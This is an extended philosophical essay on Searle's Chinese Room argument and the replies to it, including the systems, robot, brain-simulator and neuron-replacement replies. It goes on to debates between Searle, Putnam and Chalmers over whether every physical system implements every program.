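The argument works, but it assumes that there are minds behind the answers. Without that assumption, the answers show only that the program can keep two life stories apart, as novelists do. Readers can work out what a novel's heroine would say about her childhood, and the answer would not be the novelist's own, but there is no extra person who remembers that childhood. The comparison with video game characters has the same weakness. A character who speaks Chinese in the game is distinct from the console, but that doesn't mean the character understands Chinese as a player might. Searle's evidence about the man leaves open the possibility that someone in the room understands, and Cole has shown who that would not be, but he has not shown that any such person exists.

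The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Cole in 1984 and Block in 1998 both denied that a man who memorised the rules would become the system. They argued that the result would be more like a case of multiple personality, with two people in a single head, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese. The English speaker's ignorance of what the Chinese answers mean would not show that nobody understands them. In 1980 Dennett, quoted by Damper, described a stranger possibility, in which the English speaker has been "engulfed within another person" who understands Chinese.

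The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that the memorisation answer is decisive against the systems reply, and that critics who then find a second understander inside the man are making up hypotheses to save a theory. According to Damper, Harnad accepts that such speculations show that the argument is not a proof, but thinks they show nothing more. His suspicion is reasonable, because nobody had any independent evidence of a second mind in the man's head. But strong AI already implied that there would be a second mind in this case, before Searle asked anyone to memorise anything. If the right program is enough to produce a mind, it will produce one wherever it runs, including inside somebody's head.

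The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who doubts on other grounds that computation can account for consciousness, finds the second mind implausible. In a 2002 essay he imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He found it very hard to believe that carrying out a procedure could give rise to "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that did not affect the consciousness of whoever carried it out.

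Cole had already designed a thought experiment that supports the opposite view. In it, each of your neurons is conscious and fully aware of what happens to it, which is mostly receiving chemicals and releasing them onto its neighbours. If someone told these neurons that together they produce a person who understands English, they would find this as hard to believe as Penrose finds his case, and they would be wrong. Searle could reply that neurons have the causal powers to produce a mind and people with slips of paper do not. That may be so, but he would then be relying on a view about brains rather than on what the participants can tell.

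### How much rests on intuition

Searle's argument requires that the man understands no Chinese and that nothing else in the room does either. The things the man can't do support the first claim. For the second, Searle relies mostly on how absurd the alternative sounds.

Block criticised Searle's reliance on intuition in "What Intuitions about Homunculi Don't Show", his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper. Homunculi are little people who do a system's work from inside it, as the man does in the room. Block wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Searle's argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think". He argued that other considerations sometimes can and should override such intuitions, and that we might even have to change our concept of understanding if some computer-controlled robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind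 as human beings. Two years earlier, Block had himself asked readers whether the population of China could have a mind, though his main concern there was qualia.

Our concepts have changed like this before. People once classed whales as fish because they look and swim like fish, and changed their minds when biologists found that whales are more closely related to cows than to fish. But the biologists had a theory that explained a great deal about animals, and nobody in 1980 had a theory of understanding that explained nearly as much. Block's argument gives us a good reason not to treat the intuition as final, but to override it we would need a theory that deserved more confidence than the intuition.

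The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had a different reason for distrusting the intuition. In *Scientific American* in 1990, they imagined someone waving a magnet in a dark room. James Clerk Maxwell's theory holds that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and that a moving magnet produces such waves. The room stays dark, so the person concludes that Maxwell was wrong. The conclusion is mistaken, because visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second and nobody can wave a magnet nearly that fast. The Churchlands thought Searle had made a similar mistake by treating our failure to see any understanding in his room as evidence that the kind of process going on there cannot produce it.

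The comparison shows that this kind of inference can fail even when it seems obvious. It does not show that the room understands Chinese, and the Churchlands agreed with Searle that it does not. They attributed this to the room's way of computing, which they thought was nothing like the brain's. We also know why the magnet produces no visible light, because Maxwell's theory specifies how fast the waves must oscillate before we can see them, but nobody can say what would have to change about the room for it to understand.

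The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that Searle had slowed the mental computations down until we no longer think of them as understanding, just as waving a magnet by hand slows the waves down until we no longer see them as light. Dennett went further in *Fast Thinking*, claiming that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. In his view, a creature that can't work out the relevant facts about its changing surroundings in time to protect itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. If he is right, a fast computer might be intelligent even though a man working through the same program by hand would not be.

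Maudlin disagreed with Dennett, arguing that a system could be extremely slow and still meet every necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him with a hypothetical example. If we met extraterrestrials who process information a thousand times faster than we do, that would not show that we had never understood our own languages.

Maudlin has the stronger argument about understanding. Someone who takes a year to answer each letter may still understand all of them, even if she would be too slow to avoid a falling tree. Likewise, the man would know no more about hamburgers if he followed the rules a million times faster. A weaker version of Pinker's point still holds. The room's slowness may be part of why it seems absurd that the system understands, and if so, the apparent absurdity is poor evidence that it doesn't.

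Damper doubts that we should trust even our judgement about the man. Searle asks readers to imagine being someone who carries a complete program for Chinese in his head, and assumes they will know what that would be like. Damper thinks nobody can know this, because the feat is far beyond what any human being could do. He also recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and feeling that he understood multiplication more and more as he used them to solve problems. But he admits that a pupil has a teacher and knows what the problems are, whereas the man doesn't even know that he is answering questions.

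A related doubt is whether the man could be wrong about what he understands. Searle usually treats the man's report as conclusive. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, finds it hard to tell whether Searle thinks that understanding is a kind of conscious experience. Searle denied in 1982 that "understanding" is the name of a feeling or experience, but ten years later he wrote that the mind consists of qualia "right down to the ground". If understanding is not an experience, then a person could understand something without noticing, as Hauser later argued, and the man's report would not be conclusive. It would be even weaker evidence about a second mind. A train passenger may not notice that the stranger beside her understands Portuguese, but that is no reason to think he doesn't.

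We can judge the system, like the man, by what it can do, and it does far better. If asked in Chinese what a hamburger is, it would describe a patty of minced beef in a bun, and it could go on to explain beef and buns. But each explanation would consist of more Chinese symbols. If someone held up a hamburger and a teapot outside the door, the system could not say which was which, because only writing gets into the room. Memorising the rules doesn't change this. When the man walks outdoors, he sees hamburgers as well as anyone, but the rules he has learned cover only what to do with symbols.

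## Would a body or a simulated brain supply the meaning?

Many critics think a computer needs a connection between the word for hamburgers and hamburgers themselves, which the man's rules don't provide. Most of us know what hamburgers are because we have seen, cooked or eaten them. So these critics propose putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera for eyes and motors to move its arms and legs. This is the robot reply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Boden, Dennett and Harnad among the supporters of some version of it.

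People who give this reply grant that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on its causal connections with things outside the head. In 1981 Putnam imagined a brain in a vat, cut off from the world, with its nerves wired to a computer that simulates one. The brain might produce something that sounds like English, but its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because its use of the word has never had the right causal connection with one. If Putnam is right, a brain can't produce this kind of content by itself either, so we can conclude little about a computer with a body from the failure of a computer locked in a room.

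### More symbols for the man

Searle points out that this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough, and he thinks adding causal relations with the outside world achieves nothing. Suppose the man sits inside the robot in place of its computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. In another version, the camera's signals arrive as binary digits on a ticker tape, and he handles them using a longer rule book. He never sees the hamburger in front of the robot. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums up Searle's answer by describing what cameras and microphones supply as "just more Chinese".

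That is true of the man, but the robot reply doesn't require him to know what the symbols mean. Externalists hold that a symbol can be about hamburgers because of how it is connected to them, even if a component that handles the symbol knows nothing of the connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. The robot might answer "my old friend Shakey", while the man, if we telephoned him, would complain about his four walls and endless instruction books. If the robot were a giant and smashed up Tokyo, we would not charge the man with the damage. Like Cole's Chinese and Korean speakers, these cases suggest that the man is not the one who understands, but they do not show that anyone does.

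The philosopher Tim Crane argued in 1991 that if the man memorised the rules and then started acting among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. He probably would, but he would use his own eyes and what he already understands in English. His success would give us no reason to expect the same of a robot that starts out understanding nothing.

Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, made a stronger objection in *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, but thought that a computer might have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. He thought a connection that runs through a little man in the robot's head is not the right kind. Searle had shown that one causal link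 fails and concluded that they all do. Similarly, a broken thermometer isn't measuring anything if a nurse pushes its needle to the patient's temperature, but that is no reason to doubt thermometers that work.

Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones. The man passes on the same symbols in the same order as a computer's processor would. If the processor completes a connection between the world and the robot's symbols, it is therefore hard for Fodor to explain why the man breaks it.

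In 1991 Fodor gave up his earlier version of the robot reply. He now held that a system runs a program only if each symbol is the immediate cause of its effect, with nobody in between. The man reads each symbol and then decides to do what the rules require, so on this definition he is not running the program, and his failure to understand is irrelevant to strong AI. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had met. He complained that, according to Fodor, the man fails to implement the program because he intends to implement it, and that Fodor gave no argument for this.

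Searle has the stronger argument in this exchange. On Fodor's definition, the person in Turing's paper machine would not be running a chess program even while following it step by step. Fodor can define "run" this way, but he then has to explain why a willing go-between would affect meaning. His 1980 objection still holds without the new definition, because Searle needs an argument that covers every causal connection, and the man in the robot's head is only one case.

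Rapaport (1985) argued that attaching meaning to a symbol would also be algorithmic. If so, a computer could attach meanings to its own symbols by running a program. But an algorithm needs something to attach the symbol to, and a machine without a body contains only other symbols.

### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word she looks up leads to more characters she can't read, and she never learns what any of them mean. Someone who already knew a language might just manage it, as people have deciphered ancient scripts using their own languages and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a computer with nothing but symbols is in the same position as that learner. The symbol grounding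 problem is how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, not only for the people who interpret them.

A solution does not have to connect every word directly with the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) notes that the search through the dictionary ends if the reader already knows enough of the defining words, and asks how large that starting vocabulary must be.

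Harnad thought Fodor's talk of connecting symbols to the world "in the right way" made the task sound far too easy, since finding the right way is most of what a theory of cognition has to do. He proposed two kinds of representation beneath the symbols. An iconic representation is a copy of the pattern an object casts on the senses, such as a horse's shape on the retina. By comparing these copies, a system can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. But it can't identify them as horses from the copies alone, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. To do that, it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from whatever it might confuse them with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features by naming examples and being corrected.

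The system can now use the name "horse" for the right animals. If it can do the same with "stripes", it can define a zebra as a horse with stripes, and could recognise the first zebra it met from that description. Harnad thought the rest of language could get its meaning from such combinations. His method helps with Brentano's puzzle. No causal chain runs from Father Christmas to a child's thoughts, but she can form an idea of him by combining a man, a beard and a red coat. It is less clear what combination of visible features would give "unless" or "seven" its meaning.

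Harnad's proposal avoids Searle's answer to the robot reply. The symbols that reach the man have arbitrary shapes, so he cannot tell from them what the camera is pointing at, whereas the icon of a horse gets its shape from the horse. In a later encyclopedia article, also called *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (2003) added that picking out what a word refers to depends on a system's physical workings as well as its computations. A man who carried out only the robot's program would therefore leave out part of what the robot does, though this does not rescue strong AI. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's target was also narrower than Searle's. Harnad criticised only AI that works by manipulating symbols and was hopeful about a solution that added neural networks, but Searle's criticism covers neural networks too.

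In 1990 Harnad warned that a robot with grounded symbols might still lack subjective meaning. In 2003 he wrote that a robot might live among us for a lifetime, indistinguishable from a person, and yet be a zombie in the philosophical sense, behaving like a person but feeling nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2012 he took the Chinese Room to show that even a grounded robot lacks feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

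If understanding requires feeling, giving a machine a body won't settle whether it understands. Harnad said that we could never find out whether such a robot felt anything, and he doubted that consciousness could have any independent function. But someone who thinks a belief can be about hamburgers without feeling like anything has no reason to require feeling. On that view, Harnad has described much of what it would take for a robot's word to pick out hamburgers, but it is still an open question whether picking them out is enough for meaning.

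### Water pipes and a gymnasium

Other critics thought Schank's programs failed because they were so unlike brains. According to the brain simulator reply, a program could copy the sequence of nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. These critics argued that if she understands the story, the machine should too, because it goes through the same steps as her brain.

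Searle finds the appeal to a simulated brain odd coming from supporters of strong AI, who held that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaces the man's paper with water pipes. Every synapse (a junction between nerve cells) in a Chinese speaker's brain has a matching connection in the pipes, and when the man receives Chinese symbols, he looks up which valves to open in the rule book. Once he has opened the right valves, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks the man and the pipes together understand it, he replies that the man could in principle carry out all the "firings" in his imagination. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

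The man's ignorance of Chinese matters less here than in the original room, because he only opens valves and nobody would expect him to learn Chinese that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the example now depends on the intuition that waterworks don't understand anything, which is like Leibniz's intuition about the mill. Kurzweil argued in 2002 that the same reasoning would show that brains don't understand either, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. We know that brains do understand, so the apparent meaninglessness of a system's parts can't show that the system lacks understanding.

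Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, argued that the room computes in the wrong way. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet the programs of the time were much slower than brains at recognising objects. The Churchlands attributed this to the brain processing many signals in parallel rather than working through one long list of instructions. The retina, for instance, sends it almost a million signals at once.

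The Churchlands favoured connectionism, which uses networks of simple units modelled loosely on nerve cells. In their example, each unit in the first layer sends a signal to every unit in the second. Each connection has a weight that strengthens or weakens the signal. The second layer adds up the signals it receives and passes the results to a third in the same way. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network gives the desired outputs for a set of examples, so nobody has to write rules for turning inputs into outputs. What the network has learned is spread over all its weights, so it still works fairly well after losing some connections. The Churchlands claimed that such a network does not follow rules for manipulating symbols, so the Chinese Room argument would not apply to it even if the argument were sound.

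Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gave two answers. The first was the Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and each do the work of a unit or a connection in the network. The gym answers Chinese questions correctly, but no one in it understands any Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the system as a whole to learn what the words mean. The second was that a machine that works step by step can carry out any computation that a parallel machine can, and connectionists usually ran their networks on ordinary computers. So the man in the original room could do the network's arithmetic with a pencil and still understand no Chinese.

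The gym is a weak example. As Churchland and Churchland replied, no neuron in a person's brain understands English either. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, so they calculated that a fair simulation, with one person for each connection, would need at least 100 trillion people, more than the populations of 10,000 earths. They thought that if someone did assemble such a gym, we should presume that it could think. Searle allowed that a large enough gym might have mental features that none of its members had, but said these would have nothing to do with computation.

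Searle's point about step-by-step machines is harder to answer. If a network understands Chinese when it runs on an ordinary computer, then parallel processing is not what matters, and the man with the pencil could produce the same understanding. If it does not, then running the right program is not enough, which is all Searle set out to show. The Churchlands' evidence concerns speed and resistance to damage, so it does not help them choose between these answers. They admitted that nobody knew how the brain manages meaning but suspected that the answer lay beyond language, since a coyote can tell from a mound of fresh earth that a gopher is near.

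### A robot with a simulated brain

Critics can also combine these proposals in a robot whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's and whose head contains a computer simulating every synapse of a human brain. Searle agrees that we would find it irresistible to say the robot as a whole understands, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks the behaviour alone would persuade us, whether or not the computer resembled a brain. But he thinks we would regard the robot as an ingenious dummy if we then discovered that a man inside was producing this behaviour by matching meaningless symbols.

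We might well react like that, but the reaction may not be justified. Learning how something works should make us stop believing it has a property only if we know that things that work that way lack that property. If we open a doll and find a tape recorder, we stop thinking that the doll is talking to us, because we know what tape recorders do. Nobody knows that a complete simulation of a brain lacks intentionality. Searle thinks he knows this, but only because he has already accepted his own answers to the other replies.

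### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, thought that Searle's view had a strange consequence. On that view, if surgeons replaced your brain cells one by one with chips that responded to every input exactly as the cells did, you would probably keep speaking just as you do now, but you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Other people would still hear words, but to you they would be only noises that the circuits made you produce.

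The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Searle to the story. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and his surgeons replace the first of them with a radio-controlled device. When neighbouring neurons stimulate the device, a light goes on in the Chinese Room. Searle follows his rules and works switches that make the device release the right chemicals. Neither man knows about the other. Since the rest of Otto's brain receives the same signals as before, he talks and acts as he always did. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more neurons. The case raises the question of when Otto stops meaning what he says.

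It would be very surprising if Otto stopped understanding the word "hamburger" when one particular neuron among 100 billion was replaced. Searle could say instead that Otto's understanding fades. Gradual change is not a problem in itself. If someone replaces a magnet's iron with painted wood, a grain at a time, the magnetism disappears although no single grain makes the difference. But a weakening magnet picks up fewer pins, and when Searle says that he understands German less well than French, that also shows in what he can do. Otto's behaviour would not change as his understanding faded. Until the end, he would order hamburgers, complain when they were burned, and sincerely insist (or seem to insist) that he understood every word.

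The remaining possibility is that Otto never stops understanding. Searle could accept this in Pylyshyn's version, where chips replace the neurons, by saying that the chips turned out to have the causal powers that matter. He had always allowed that something other than neurons might have them. He could not say the same of Otto. Once the last neuron has gone, a man following rules controls Otto's whole brain, which makes Otto very like the robot in the combination reply. If Otto still understands, that robot might too. Searle therefore has to hold that Otto's understanding disappears at some stage, although Otto's friends could not detect this and nothing Otto says could reveal it. Chalmers later used a similar series of replacements to argue about conscious experience.

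An externalist has a further reason to think that Otto's words keep their meaning. His eyes still work and hamburgers still cause him to say "hamburger", so his words still have the connections with the world that the original Chinese Room lacked.

### Digestion, photosynthesis and understanding

Searle resists all these cases because of his positive view, biological naturalism, which holds that the brain causes mental states through specific biological processes, as the stomach causes digestion. For example, he says that at least some kinds of thirst occur because angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire. Since brains cause minds, he argues, anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He compares this to an electric engine, which must have at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast but need not burn petrol.

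Searle argues that a simulation doesn't have these powers, however accurate it is. A perfect computer model of a stomach can't digest a pizza, and a model of burning petrol won't move a car. He had made the same point in 1980, when he wrote that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and simulated photosynthesis produces no sugar. He thought people expect something different from a simulated mind because they are dualists without realising it. They attack Descartes's idea that the mind is a separate substance, but they still believe that the mind has no essential connection with the physical properties of the brain.

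These examples show that simulating a process doesn't always reproduce it, but some simulations do. A computer that simulates a clerk adding up a bill produces a correct total, which the customer can pay. Searle would say that the computer produces only marks that we read as a total, because a machine that prints "4" doesn't know that "4" means 4. But that answer assumes that the machine understands nothing, so he can't use it to show that understanding is like digestion. The charge of dualism isn't quite fair either, because a functionalist can agree that every mind depends on something physical, even if not always on the same thing.

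Searle's critics most often complain that he never says which of the brain's causal powers matter. Churchland and Churchland point out that he can't mean all of them, because brains also smell bad when they rot and can harbour slow viruses, and a thinking machine needs those powers no more than an aircraft needs to lay eggs. They cite an artificial retina that Carver Mead built at the California Institute of Technology, using electronic circuits based on the anatomy of a cat's retina. It responds to real light, so it is not a mere simulation, and its output is strikingly similar to a real retina's, though it contains none of the chemicals that nerve cells use. The Churchlands don't claim that it sees anything, since it has no brain to send its signals to, but it does show that at least one part of the nervous system's work can be done without the nervous system's chemistry.

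Searle says that this is an empirical question, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. To some extent this is a good reply. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone could explain how, and Searle can likewise know that brains cause understanding without knowing which of their properties are responsible. But he also claims to know that the relevant powers do not consist in going through the right pattern of states. A functionalist agrees that brains cause minds, but thinks they do it by going through the right pattern of states. Searle's remarks about thirst and digestion don't rule this out. He relies on the Chinese Room to do that, so biological naturalism gives him no independent argument against computation.

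Understanding also seems harder to test for than photosynthesis. A chemist can check whether a substitute for chlorophyll works by shining a light on it and testing for sugar. Searle rejects behaviour as a test of understanding, and Otto's case suggests that the subject's own word would be no better, so it is unclear what a scientist should measure instead. Yet Searle was sometimes confident about the result. He admitted that there was no logical reason why his own computers, which gave off heat and a humming noise, could not also give off consciousness, but said that scientifically the idea was out of the question. He cited no experiment that had ruled it out.

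## Is there a fact about which program a physical system runs?

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer really runs one program rather than another. By 1990 he thought this was a mistake. He presented a second argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, and repeated it in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). The Chinese Room was meant to show that symbols and rules have no meaning of their own. The second argument was meant to show that a physical object has symbols and rules only because people assign them to it.

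### The wall behind Searle's back

Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes a logic gate that works because a cat strains at its leash when it sees two mice. Searle thinks such examples are possible because computers do not have to produce any particular physical effect. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but it has to mix fuel with air, which limits the choice of materials. For a computer, we only have to be able to treat its states as 0s and 1s, and Searle thinks we can treat almost anything that way.

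His example is the wall behind him. Its molecules move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so the wall is running WordStar. If the wall is big enough, it is also running every other program, including any program that a brain runs. It would then be true that a brain runs a certain program, but that would not distinguish brains from walls.

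Searle admits that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thinks a deeper problem would remain. He compares computers to chairs. We might discover natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would not function as chairs until somebody used or regarded them that way. Similarly, scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain that matches a text-editing program, but he thinks the brain would be computing only relative to someone who interpreted the events as computation.

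If Searle is right, computation cannot be what makes something a mind. Whether you are thirsty does not seem to depend on how anyone else interprets your neurons, and an interpreter would already need a mind. A brain also has no user to interpret it, as a computer from a shop does. Searle concludes that "the brain is a digital computer" lacks a clear sense, rather than being false. In The New York Review of Books, he allowed that someone might still give it one.

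### Putnam's rock

Putnam had reached a similar conclusion in 1988, although he had developed computational functionalism himself. He argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one affected by its surroundings, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a device with a fixed number of states that follows a table, like the drinks machine. Chalmers sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). The proof begins with automata that have no inputs or outputs.

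Suppose a machine's table has only two rules: from A, go to B, and from B, go to A. If the machine starts in A, it will go through A, B, A, B. Now suppose a rock is warming in the morning sun.

| Time | Temperature of the rock | State we assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 11°C | A |
| 8:10 | 12°C | B |
| 8:20 | 13°C | A |
| 8:30 | 14°C | B |

Here "A" means being at 11 or 13 degrees, and "B" means being at 12 or 14. The rock went from A to B, back to A, and then to B again. If a system implements a table whenever we can match its states with the table's in this way, the rock implemented this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, which uses a similar rock, calls this view the simple mapping account of computation.

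We could just as easily have described the rock as going through A, B, C, A, by using "A" for 11 or 14 degrees, "B" for 12 and "C" for 13. The method works for any such table, as long as the rock is in a new physical state at each step, so that no state needs two names. Putnam argued that ordinary objects never return to exactly the same total state, because radiation from natural clocks keeps affecting them.

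Chalmers does not rely on the objection that being at 11 or 13 degrees isn't a real state, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. Ordinary computers also make the line hard to draw, because many arrangements of electric charge can count as having an unsaved document.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that a table specifies what a machine would do whenever it was in a given state, not only what it did on one occasion. If a cloud had covered the sun at 8:20, the rock might have stayed at 13 degrees, and so in A, when the table requires it to go to B. The rock went from A to B because the sun warmed it, not because being in A caused the change.

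Putnam argued that each of the rock's states determined the next. But as Chalmers points out, Putnam's argument also used information about the rock's surroundings during the next interval. With enough of that information, anyone can predict the next state without showing that the present state causes it.

The mapping also doesn't cover rules for states the rock was never in. Suppose we add a third rule to our first table: from C, go to A. The rock was never in C that morning, and our mapping doesn't specify what would count as the rock being in C. At best, the rock has matched one run of the machine. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be a cognitive system.

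A slightly better object than a rock can avoid both problems. Chalmers imagines a system that contains a clock, which goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, we match the clock's states with A, B, A, B. When it is at 2, we match them with C, A, B, A. The system now follows all three rules reliably, because if the dial had been at 2 instead of 1, the system would have started in C and gone to A. In this way, a clock and a dial can implement any automaton that has no inputs.

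Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Without inputs, an automaton can only go through a fixed series of states until it starts to repeat itself, so it is not surprising that a clock can do the same.

### Adding inputs

Inputs matter a great deal because a system's next state can depend on them. A drinks machine in S1 moves to S2 if it receives 5 cents but stays in S1 if it receives 10. A clock would keep ticking in the same way if either coin were dropped on it.

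We can test the rock by changing our table. Under the new rules, the system switches between A and B if nobody taps it and stays in the same state if somebody does. Tapping a rock does not stop the sun from warming it, so a tapped rock would still go from A to B. The rock therefore fails the test, even if nobody tapped it that morning.

Block applies the same test to the wall. We could label two features of the wall "0" and "1", label a feature it has a moment later "1", and say that the wall has added 0 and 1. But if the wall were really adding, it would have produced 0 if both inputs had been 0, and the labels give us no reason to think it would have. Likewise, WordStar displays a different letter if the user presses a different key, and Chalmers thinks the wall almost certainly lacks a suitable causal organisation.

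Putnam accepted that automata with inputs and outputs are harder to implement, but he argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them. If he is right, internal states make no difference, and functionalism loses the advantage it gained over behaviourism by taking them into account.

His argument fails as it stands because it covers only the inputs that the system actually receives, but Chalmers again repairs it. Imagine a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. Suppose the first machine also has a dial and a complete record of its inputs. We can match each possible record with the state that the prime-testing machine would have reached after the same inputs. Since each new input produces a new record, the matching never fails. The first machine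 therefore counts as running the second machine's table, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

The result would be just as strange for people. If minds depended on automata of this kind, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera that recorded everything.

### States with parts

Chalmers thinks the trouble comes from treating each state as having no internal structure. He proposes combinatorial-state automata, whose states have several components. The rules specify how each component's next value depends on the present values of the others and on the input. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component and respond correctly to every combination of values, including those that never occur.

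Suppose an automaton has two components, each either on or off, that exchange values at every step. The two halves of a rock don't implement it with hot as on and cold as off, because if we heat only the left half, heat spreads until both halves are lukewarm, and they don't exchange temperatures. Two electronic switches with the right wiring would implement it. A description of a brain might have billions of components, which would make it far harder to satisfy by accident.

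Keeping records no longer helps much. Each component would have to record the values of all the components, because its next value might depend on any of them. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers points out that such a system would soon be larger than the known universe.

Chalmers admits that his account is imperfect. The enormous record-keeping system is still logically possible, and he thinks it should not count as an implementation. Requiring separate regions may also exclude too much, since ordinary computers often move a stored value from one part of memory to another. Brown also argues that finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations, much like the ones Chalmers was trying to avoid. Chalmers had suggested using such automata to describe people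 who are blind, deaf and paralysed. But he also says that their brains would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex, so we can treat signals arriving there as inputs.

Maudlin raised a different doubt in 1989. Suppose someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a system. Everything that actually happens stays the same, but the system would no longer respond correctly to certain other inputs, so it no longer implements its original program. Maudlin found it implausible that this could remove a conscious experience. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, also objects to Chalmers's reliance on what a system would have done given other inputs.

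Their objection may be a good argument against explaining consciousness by computation, but it does not show that there is no fact about which program a system runs. Whether a car's brakes work is a fact about the car, even on a journey when nobody uses them. What a system would have done in other circumstances also clearly matters to whether it understands. A man who answers "yes" to your question, but would have answered "yes" to any question, gives us no reason to think he understood it.

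### What is left to interpretation

According to Block, Searle acknowledged in 1992 that computation depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances, but still denied that there was a fact about whether the brain is a computer. Block agrees that interpretation makes some difference, and gives the example of a logic gate whose inputs and output are each either 4 or 7 volts.

| Inputs | Output | If 4 volts means 1 | If 4 volts means 0 |
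|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| 4 and 7 | 7 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 7 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

Suppose a circuit outputs 4 volts when both its inputs are 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. If 4 volts means 1 and 7 volts means 0, it is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the meanings are swapped, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the circuit settles which it is. But neither choice makes it an exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match. An exclusive-or gate gives each answer for two of the four input combinations, whereas this circuit outputs 4 volts for one combination and 7 volts for the other three.

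The remaining choice between descriptions of the gate should not worry functionalists much, because both descriptions fit the same pattern of causes and effects, and functionalists define states by their places in such a pattern. The names "0" and "1" matter no more than "S1" and "S2" did for the drinks machine.

Functionalists can answer Searle's comparison with chairs in a similar way. He accepts that we could discover a pattern in his brain that matches a program, and denies only that the pattern would be a computation without an interpreter. But functionalists need only the pattern, so if Searle reserves the word "computation" for patterns that somebody interprets, they can use another word.

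Searle also argues that a pattern can't explain anything, because it has no causal powers beyond those of the physical system that has it. One reply uses an example of Putnam's, which Block uses to argue a related point, that more detailed explanations don't make less detailed ones unnecessary. A rigid round peg one inch across will not go through a square hole with sides about 0.7 inches long. The peg's shape and rigidity explain why, whether it is made of wood or glass, even though it has no powers beyond those of its molecules. Block thinks programs can explain what computers do in the same way.

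A system can still run more than one program at once. Everything implements an automaton with just one state, and a brain probably implements many automata, depending on which parts we consider and in how much detail. Chalmers thinks this is harmless, since each description is objectively true or false. But Shagrir argues that theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata simultaneously. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds, and Shagrir thinks this counts against the view. Chalmers accepts this consequence for a computer that runs two sufficiently advanced AI programs, and for the Chinese Room, where the man's brain implements one automaton and the marks on paper implement another.

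### Does a rock compute anything?

On Chalmers's account, a rock does not run WordStar, but it does run some very simple automata. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini wants a stricter account, on which most objects do not compute at all. He holds that computing systems are mechanisms and that they do not need to represent anything to compute.

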